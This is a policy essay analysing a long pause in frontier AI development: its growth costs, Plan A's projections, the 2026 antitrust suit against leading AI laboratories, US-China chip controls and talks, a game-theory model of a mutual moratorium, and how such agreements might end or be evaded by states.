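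Suppose every adult of working age has a job and each pensioner receives half the average wage. With 31 pensioners per 100 workers, pensions take 15.5% of wages. With 52, they take 26%, and workers keep about 12% less of what they earn. Output per worker would have to rise by about 14% to offset that loss, which over 37 years is a little under 0.4% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year could manage this, but in one growing at 1% it would absorb a large part of the gains, and pensioners and workers would disagree over how to divide the rest.

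Ageing belongs under B in the earlier sum, so it counts against a pause only to the extent that newer AI would have eased the burden.

### How much growth is left in today's AI?

AI would continue to add to economic growth during a pause in frontier development, because most organisations have barely begun to use what exists. The US Census Bureau's business surveys show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months, as of summer 2026. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, every firm would be using AI in another 13 years. However, adoption rarely grows at a steady rate, and a firm can count as a user while doing very little with AI.

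Large companies could also use AI much more than they do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports a study by MIT FutureTech, which found that AI adoption among companies in the S&P 500 share index rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, with no detectable effect on productivity so far. The brief also gives OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, which 98% of OpenAI's own staff had used in the previous month, compared with 17% of users at other organisations and 1% of individual users. The gap is large, though most workplaces may never get close to 98%, because OpenAI's staff are enthusiasts with unlimited access.

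Electricity spread in a similar way. Electric motors supplied only around 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. A pause might even help companies reorganise around AI, since they wouldn't have to wonder whether next year's model would make the work pointless.

Estimates of how much AI will raise productivity vary widely. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that it would raise total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital, by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. Both estimates were for AI much like the systems of the time, so a pause at the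 2026 level would still allow these gains.

The OECD projects that ageing will cut its members' growth in income per person from 1.0% a year in 2006–19 to 0.6% in 2024–60. Adding Goldman's 1.5 points for the first ten years gives a rough picture of an early freeze:

| Average income per person, starting at 100 | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as in 2006–19 (1.0% a year) | 110 | 135 |
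| Growth slowed by ageing (0.6% a year) | 106 | 120 |
| Slowed by ageing, plus 1.5 points a year from existing AI for ten years | 123 | 139 |

On these figures, people would be better off after ten years of a pause than if the old trend had continued. Stagnation would come later, once companies had finished adopting today's AI. Growth would then fall back to 0.6% a year, and someone who turned 20 in the thirtieth year of the pause would have seen average income rise by only 13% in their lifetime. If Acemoglu is right, stagnation would begin almost at once, though someone that sceptical about AI may not expect the next models to add much either.

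Most of the growth that an early freeze gives up would come from AI that nobody has built. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, analyses only specialised AI, but it says that AI that could do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth".

### Plan A's abundance

Plan A aims to get that growth before the pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading permits for compute. The AI Futures Project describes world GDP rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. In Alexander's summary, the most dramatic growth takes place in special economic zones under international monitoring, partly to prevent anyone from using the new technology to make weapons and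 partly to keep the giant factories away from people's homes.

Most people would share in this through the citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend would rise 64-fold in those two years, while an economy that can double only once a year would grow fourfold at most. Most of the increase must therefore come from the dividend taking a larger share of income, or from how the plan measures prices when goods become extremely cheap.

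Many readers doubt the growth figures. The Windfall Trust notes that the plan's economic model assumes AI can replace human researchers and that tasks requiring a human presence, such as some kinds of care, hardly matter to total output. Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and his co-authors estimated that AI's contribution to research is rising but still too small to make progress self-reinforcing. They also found that automating AI research would do little for the wider economy if the resulting models were good only at AI research. Séb Krier, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI would spread so quickly or that governments could fund such a large welfare state by selling data-centre permits.

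*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) calls the projections overly optimistic but not crazy, and argues that the plan would still make sense with much slower growth. That seems right for the plan's safety measures but less so for its politics, because the dividend is supposed to keep people content after they lose their jobs. If AI replaced workers on schedule but the economy grew by 10% a year instead of 85%, governments would have far less money to compensate them.

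Even if the money arrived, nobody knows whether people would become more generous. Friedman's theory suggests that they would, since almost everyone would be far richer. But his examples come from societies where most adults earned their living. With 8% of Americans in paid work, nearly everyone's income would depend on a payment set by the government, and elections could become contests over its size. Kokotajlo expects the change to destroy today's political factions and create new ones, whose ideologies would draw partly on ideas from AI systems.

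Smaller shocks have already hurt politics in places that lost jobs while the country as a whole grew richer. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that American districts more exposed to Chinese import competition became more polarised and, on balance, shifted towards Republicans. The job losses were concentrated in particular towns, and the government did little to compensate them. Plan A's dividend would compensate people better, but Plan A would also cause much larger job losses.

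A pause at today's level would prevent most of that upheaval. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace more than 9% of American workers over a ten-year transition. Spread evenly, that is about 0.9% a year, which a normal labour market could probably absorb. Anthropic has said it would support slowing AI down if workers were losing jobs faster than the economy could adjust, as long as the rules applied to every company.

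The stagnation argument is strongest against a pause that begins early and lasts for decades. A ten-year pause at today's level of AI would probably bring moderate growth and moderate disruption. Pausing once AI reaches expert level would make stagnation very unlikely, but society would have to cope with extreme wealth and the end of most jobs at the same time. A country with a strong welfare state and a trusted government might reasonably choose the later pause, but the early one looks safer for a country whose politics is already failing.

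### Who gains when the frontier stops?

Smaller AI companies fear that a pause would keep the current leaders permanently ahead. In September 2026, WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* collected their objections to the slowdown that the chief executives had just endorsed. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimated that his institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that whoever had the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a freeze would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that challengers shut out of a market can only sell themselves to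 the leader or go out of business.

Kokotajlo expects the reverse under Plan A. Companies would publish their methods and all be allowed to train up to the same ceiling, so he expects followers to catch up while the leaders wait, making AI a commodity. When customers can easily switch between near-identical models, no seller can charge much more than it costs to run them.

Both predictions can be right, because they concern different rules. If every company had to stop where it was, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind throughout the pause. Under a common ceiling at the leaders' level, it could close the gap in perhaps a year. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be harder on challengers than either rule. The owner of a frontier model could keep selling it, while the compute limit would stop anyone else from training an equally capable model until methods had improved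 a lot. Challengers could still build products on models whose weights are public, but those models are usually not the best.

Even if companies had equally capable models, those with the most data centres and customers would keep those advantages. If governments also limited the supply of chips, a newcomer could not simply buy the computing power it needed to compete. Owners of scarce permits also tend to oppose issuing more of them. New York capped its taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a single one could sell for more than $1 million. This gave owners a strong reason to oppose new licences, even if the city needed more taxis. AI companies with protected positions could similarly lobby to prolong a pause after it was no longer needed for safety.

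### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying customers in the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, and that the agreement makes their subscriptions worth less. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly agreed with it within hours.

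The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety reasons, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). But they object that the joint approach "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

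The plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough without facts that suggest they arranged it. Musk publicly supported an idea when he posted "Dario is right", but it's doubtful that this also amounts to accepting an offer. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which staff at several laboratories said that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone.

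If there was an agreement, its legality depends on what it covered. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and shared warnings about threats lawful. Courts judge these under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The firm thinks that defence would be weak for a pact to slow innovation, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. A 1978 case suggests the same. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and left it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous.

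Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, agree that companies don't need an exemption to work together on safety. The voluntary accord that President Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September gives them no immunity.

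The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused the separation in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That month, four nonprofits sued in a California state court with the opposite aim, asking a judge to stop five companies, including all four defendants in the antitrust suit, from developing or releasing new models.

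An antitrust suit mainly threatens voluntary slowdowns. A pause of five years or more would almost certainly need legislation or a treaty, and a law ordering companies to stop would remove the accusation of collusion. But if that law protected the leading companies, it would still harm their customers and challengers.

### Keeping the market open

The simplest protection against fixed market positions would be a common ceiling. Governments could let any company that met the security rules train models up to the leaders' level, but no further. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, favoured rules of this kind, which help small laboratories catch up, and opposed rules that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies. The drawback is that more organisations would have dangerous models to protect from theft.

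If a pause banned all new training, governments could make the leading AI companies license their existing models. A 1956 settlement required AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents for free, including those of its research arm, Bell Labs. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that other inventors then built more on Bell's patents, and that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. But there was no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. Licensing AI models would probably also fail to increase innovation by others if the leading companies controlled the data centres needed to run them.

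Shared access would deal with both problems. A regulator could require the leading companies to run their models for rivals at a set price, much as many electricity markets let competing suppliers use the same wires. The weights would stay in secure data centres, and a challenger such as Cohere could build and sell its own products on the best model available. Setting the price would be difficult, because the owners would have little reason to maintain the service or make it cheaper to run if the price was too low, and challengers would still be unable to compete if it was too high.

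## Which countries would gain or lose power during a long pause?

The United States leads in AI and China comes second, so the effect of a pause on the balance of power depends mostly on who takes part. The United States could pause alone, pause with other democracies while denying China chips, or pause with China. China would gain most if the United States paused alone, and the balance in AI would change least if China joined the pause.

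### If the United States paused alone

China's best models are about half a year behind America's. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests where the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did that long ago. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said six to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had been unable to follow American ones.

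Test scores measure performance on tests, which developers can train for. The figure of 13 to 14 months is an estimate of how well China would do alone, which nobody can observe. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The companies train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy similar training material later at a lower price.

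If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could go on copying them until they caught up. After that, they would have to make their own discoveries and would probably slow down. The table is based on an American lead of 6.5 months and a complete five-year halt by American companies.

| Speed of Chinese progress, compared with today's American pace | Time until China catches up | China's lead after five years, in months of progress at today's American pace |
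|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.5 months | 53.5 |
| Half | 13 months | 23.5 |
| A quarter | 26 months | 8.5 |

For the American lead to last five years, Chinese progress would have to fall to about a ninth of today's American pace. That could happen if, as Kokotajlo expects, Chinese companies slowed down once they had nobody to follow. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who used to run HTC's business in China, also rejects the idea that China would win if the United States slowed down, calling it "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. But a Chinese company that had caught up with OpenAI would have strong commercial reasons to go further, and a long pause would give it years to do so.

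ChinaTalk is optimistic about two milder policies. It concludes that limiting American companies' compute would take away a chunk of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its compute falls behind by only about a third of a step. ChinaTalk also argues that American companies could hold back finished models for six more months without losing ground, because Chinese developers learn from those models and would get them six months later too. Neither policy stops development, so these conclusions offer little reassurance about a five-year halt.

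The United States would keep a large advantage in chips even if China's models became better. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's, while 80,000 Hours says roughly 16 times. Such estimates vary because smuggled and rented chips are hard to count. Parrack points out that more chips mean more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, in the armed forces. A pause on training would free all those chips to run existing models. Running nine times as many copies could make up for American models being slightly worse, but not if China's models could do things that no American model could, such as reliably breaking into well-defended military networks.

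### If democracies paused and kept chips from China

Amodei wants democracies to extend their lead in AI before using any of it to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but not building it may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. He also asked it to block chip smuggling, unauthorised distillation, and the renting of chips in data centres outside China.

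He would then negotiate with Beijing. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists the agreements he has in mind, starting with the easiest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little. This is plausible for short delays. A lead of six and a half months would be more than four times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. But a long pause lasts at least 60 months, and Amodei isn't proposing one.

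Even perfect export controls, under which China never got another advanced chip, probably wouldn't preserve an American lead through a ten-year pause. They might preserve it through a five-year pause if research slowed a great deal. Chinese developers already have enough compute to train models close to the frontier, and better methods would let them do more with it. At the threefold yearly improvement discussed earlier, their existing chips could do the work of ten times as many after about two years. At 1.5-fold a year, this would take between five and six years. Methods would improve more slowly if American companies, which had done much of the earlier research, stopped publishing it or doing it.

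The actual chip export controls have many gaps. The most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, and that China is "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Even if he is right, a pause could last long enough for China to catch up in chips too.

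On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best.

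China can also retaliate against an American embargo. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre, told Bloomberg that Washington "has to tread carefully" because China can restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones. He added that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Over a long pause, the embargo would have to survive repeated trade disputes and several changes of president.

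### What Washington and Beijing think of slowing down

Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, but Trump rejects the slowdown. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*) and has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" (The Indian Express, *The AI safety debate*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told the other leaders that AI had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

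Chinese officials objected mostly to the other half of Amodei's plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presents the commerce ministry's attack alongside Amodei's requests on chips and data centres. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Leicht and Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that anyone is ready more than they disagree with the American government's approach. Singer thinks China's reaction probably reflects its rivalry with the United States rather than a settled view, and says the science of checking compliance is still young.

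China has reason to be suspicious of a pause. If the United States stopped training while keeping chips from China, and then asked China to stop too, China would have to accept second place for as long as the agreement lasted. It would be much more likely to accept a ceiling that applied to both countries, which would let its companies catch up.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. These are good objections to treating every month as decisive, but they are weaker against a lead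 of several years, which China could gain from a long American pause.

### When would self-interest favour a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two rival states would both choose to pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

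Each state in the model either races or pauses. A state that gets superintelligence safely receives a payoff of 1. If its rival gets it safely, the state receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. With W = 1, the loser gets nothing, which is close to Trump's view. If the winner loses control of the technology, both states receive −C, where C is the harm from that catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning. The chance of such a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

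A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here s is the state's own level of safety and s′ is its rival's. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. Suppose the two states are equally capable (W = 1) and luck plays a fairly small part (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation). If both do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82%.

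The table gives the results for C = 5, which means losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good.

| Payoff to the first state | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| First state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

For example, racing against a paused rival gives 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, which is worse than the 0.50 from pausing too. Racing is slightly less bad than pausing if the rival races. A joint pause and a race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on whether each state trusts the other.

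At lower values of C, trust isn't enough. If C is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race. Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. The general condition for an equally capable state to pause alongside a paused rival is

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

The two thresholds depend heavily on the winner's advantage. If W falls to 0.7, so that losing the race without a catastrophe is still worth 0.3, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, C would have to reach about 2.9 before a joint pause was stable.

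But the result depends most on how Roussel and colleagues define a pause, which is closer to very careful development than to a halt. In their model, if two states both pause, they still get superintelligence, with no risk, and each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of winning.

If a paused state had no chance of winning, it would have no reason to pause alone. With C = 5, its payoff would be −0.75 if it stopped while its rival raced, and −0.33 if it raced too. Raising C doesn't change which option is better, because the danger in the model is 15% whether one state races or both do. A joint halt could still be stable. A state that raced against a halted rival would be certain to win the race but would still run the 15% risk, for a payoff of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. Both states would therefore keep to the agreement if they valued the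 existing balance of power at more than 0.10.

Amodei's plan also faces a difficulty in this model. Suppose the leading state would win 73% of the time if both did the same thing. It would join a pause once C passed about 0.4, but the trailing state would join only once C reached about 2.8, because racing gives it a chance to overtake. A larger American lead thus makes it easier for the United States to slow down but harder to persuade China to do so. Export controls might still be worthwhile if they gave Washington something to trade, such as chips in return for inspections.

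Each state moves only once in this game, and nobody cheats in secret. Real governments would also act on their own estimates of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public take the danger more seriously than they used to, citing opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence is Western, and none of it covers the views in 2026 of Trump or Xi Jinping, whose beliefs matter most. A president who considers AI takeover a hoax will estimate C to be near zero and choose to race.

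### The talks so far

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about slowing it down. Their trade negotiators held a first dialogue in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Just before Xi's visit to Washington that month, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts doubted the leaders would agree to one. The Atlantic Council, another Washington research centre, took a similar view in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, although the title continues, "Don't count them out either."

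The visit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Washington calling it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calling it an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence.

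On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the talks to lead the US and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

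Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He said China's army wants AI to act faster than its enemies. The desire for speed gives both China's army and American commanders a reason to interpret any such rule loosely.

The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of early December 2026, nothing they have announced limits how capable AI may become. The incident channel would be useful under a verified agreement, but such an agreement would also need inspectors, a register of chips and a common ceiling. The two governments have announced no negotiations on these.

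### If both countries stopped

A verified agreement to pause would leave the United States and China close in AI capability. If each stopped at its current level, the United States would stay half a year ahead. If both could advance to the same limit, China could catch up in perhaps a year. Older sources of power would then matter more, and they favour different countries over different periods.

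China would benefit from its manufacturing strength during a long pause. It produces nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, compared with about 17% for the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world total and almost nine times the American figure. If AI stays at one level for ten years, much of its economic and military value will come from putting it into factories, drones and ships, which China can build faster. The United States would have more chips to run its models on, so it might do better in software and services.

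Population trends slowly favour the United States. The United Nations projected in 2024 that China's population would fall from 1.42 billion to about 1.26 billion by 2050, while America's would grow. China's projected decline averages less than half a percent a year, so it would matter far more in a 30-year pause than in a 10-year one.

China is also building nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year. At that rate it would have 1,600 by 2035, close to the roughly 1,770 the United States had deployed in 2025. A pause wouldn't stop this buildup, but it could keep nuclear deterrence working. Deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack, and much more capable AI might remove that ability by finding hidden submarines or disabling the systems that control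 missiles.

The United States has dozens of treaty allies, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, while China has only North Korea. Ten years of tariff disputes might push some US allies away, but no plausible change in AI over that time would give China an equivalent network.

Taiwan is the most dangerous place for this balance to shift. American intelligence officials have said that Xi ordered his army to be ready to invade by 2027, though that doesn't mean he has decided to invade. A blockade would cut off TSMC's chips, which would hurt the United States badly during a race. During a pause, the United States would need fewer new chips and might have less reason to defend the island. But a race could also give China a motive to attack before American superintelligence made an attack hopeless, and a verified pause would remove that motive. Removing it would probably matter more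 than weakening deterrence somewhat, because fear of permanent defeat is a stronger reason for war.

Over ten years, a verified pause would probably help China somewhat compared with a race that the United States was winning. It would also protect both countries from losing that race. Over 30 years, China's shrinking population and America's alliances make the outcome much harder to predict, and a third country such as India could change it.

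### Countries outside the deal

Most countries have no frontier AI of their own, and a deal between two powers could help or hurt them depending on its rules. If every country could develop AI up to the same limit, one whose best company was three years behind could catch up fully during a five-year pause. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would largely prevent this by setting a low limit on training and denying chips to countries that refuse to join.

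The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent. Most countries permanently renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Those five still have their weapons. An AI treaty would be fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop training frontier models too. But they would keep the best existing models and most of the chips, and could veto inspections of themselves.

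Smaller countries are already affected by rules written for the contest between the United States and China. The November chip controls apply to Singapore and Brazil because Chinese companies might rent computers there. Kumari warns that countries outside this contest could lose influence over how governments regulate AI.

Competition between the US and China does bring developing countries some benefits. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that Xi has offered them help with AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of large developing countries. When Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. If the two powers stopped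 competing, countries like Egypt would get fewer such offers.

A few countries could bargain for more power. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. An agreement would be hard to enforce without the Dutch and South Korean governments, so they could demand a share of the chips or a seat on the council that approves training runs. Countries like Kenya and Peru have nothing comparable to offer. A fair agreement would have to guarantee them affordable access to existing models and a vote on any rise in the ceiling.

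### When is a shift in power bad for the world?

If a Chinese company takes customers from OpenAI, Americans lose money and influence, but people in Jakarta may get a better service at a lower price. Losses like these are much of what American politicians mean by losing the race. They don't matter when judging a pause by its effect on the whole world, because other countries gain roughly what the United States loses.

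A shift in power harms the world when it makes a large war more likely, or when it lets one government dominate the others with nobody able to resist. It also harms people who come under harsher rule. Taiwan's 23 million people would lose a great deal of freedom if China, which has a very low Freedom House score, conquered the island. American domination wouldn't be safe for everybody else either, because people in other countries can't vote in American elections and the checks on the president have weakened.

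By this standard, a long unilateral pause looks worst. China would probably gain a lead of months or years and might use it to build superintelligence. The world would then still face the danger that the pause was supposed to prevent, and the United States would have lost most of its influence over how China handled it. Under a verified agreement, the two countries would remain rivals, but each could still deter the other, and neither could use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else while the agreement held.

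## How would a long pause end?

Governments could restart frontier development together, on terms they had agreed in advance. The pause agreement could also break down and the race could resume, or the pause could last for generations because nobody dared to lift it. Each ending would affect society differently, and a country that chooses to pause can't be sure which one it will get.

### A planned restart

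In Plan A, the pause ends around 2040, when researchers are very confident that expert-level AI has trustworthy goals. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that governments then give AI systems the final say over a few powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to set ordinary policy. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI would refuse. The move to superintelligence comes later, and Alexander would let the AI systems take until 2100 to be sure it was safe.

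In this ending, the United States and China would have kept a bargain for ten years, and each would have inspectors who knew the other's data centres. It would also put machines in control of nuclear weapons, which would be a terrible mistake if the researchers were wrong.

Any agreement to pause needs a rule for when development restarts. A fixed date encourages each country to stockpile chips for that day. A safety test avoids this, but developers may never pass it. A vote can give one country a veto, as the consensus rule in the MIRI treaty does. Raising the ceiling in small, scheduled steps looks safer, because no single decision would release ten years of stored-up progress.

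Some campaigners see frontier AI development as an emergency and would start a pause before deciding how it should end. But governments are unlikely to give up something so valuable without knowing how they might get it back.

### Why an agreement might break down

Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two mainly because it expects any deal to fail eventually. Alexander cites examples from arms control. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years before the United States left it in 2018.

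The Iran nuclear deal is the more worrying precedent. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew because a new president thought it was a bad deal. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

Secret projects are another danger. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, so a country could hide 1.5%. Alexander reports Plan A's calculation that a project using the hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that four times as many chips make research twice as fast. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips would then work at about 12% of full speed and need about eight years to do what the whole industry does in one. Its chips would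 also wear out, perhaps after five years of use.

Rodriguez and Cox report that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects. That should be true in the early 2030s, while Plan A's ceiling is rising. But the ceiling stays fixed from 2035 to 2040, so a secret project could catch up. The legal projects' lead therefore offers the least protection during the part of the plan that is actually a long pause.

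Better methods make all of this worse, because a hidden cluster of a given size can do more each year.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation, gives a more pessimistic view. Antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, doubts that governments could restrict the training of new models for more than three or four years before somebody cheated. Unlike a secret nuclear weapon, which deters nobody who doesn't know about it, secret AI is useful from the first day. The three or four years are only a guess, though, and antra doesn't consider what inspectors could do.

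*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* warns that when a pause collapses, the race may resume under worse geopolitical conditions than before. Each government would suspect the other of having cheated for years. Each would have a complete register of its own country's chips and the legal power to control them, so it could put the whole industry to work on a national project within weeks. Companies, courts and the public would probably have less influence over that race than over the one in 2026.

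### A clock that runs while nobody cheats

An agreement can also weaken while both countries obey it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Each country's compute doubles every six months, and its potential research speed, which rises with the square root of compute, doubles every year.

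If the follower started a secret project on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. That is longer than its six-month lag because about 81% of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer.

If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has four times as much compute and needs only 8.6 months to cover the same distance. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the project and restart its own research within that time, so the longer the follower waits, the less warning the leader has, even though the visible gap between the two countries never changes.

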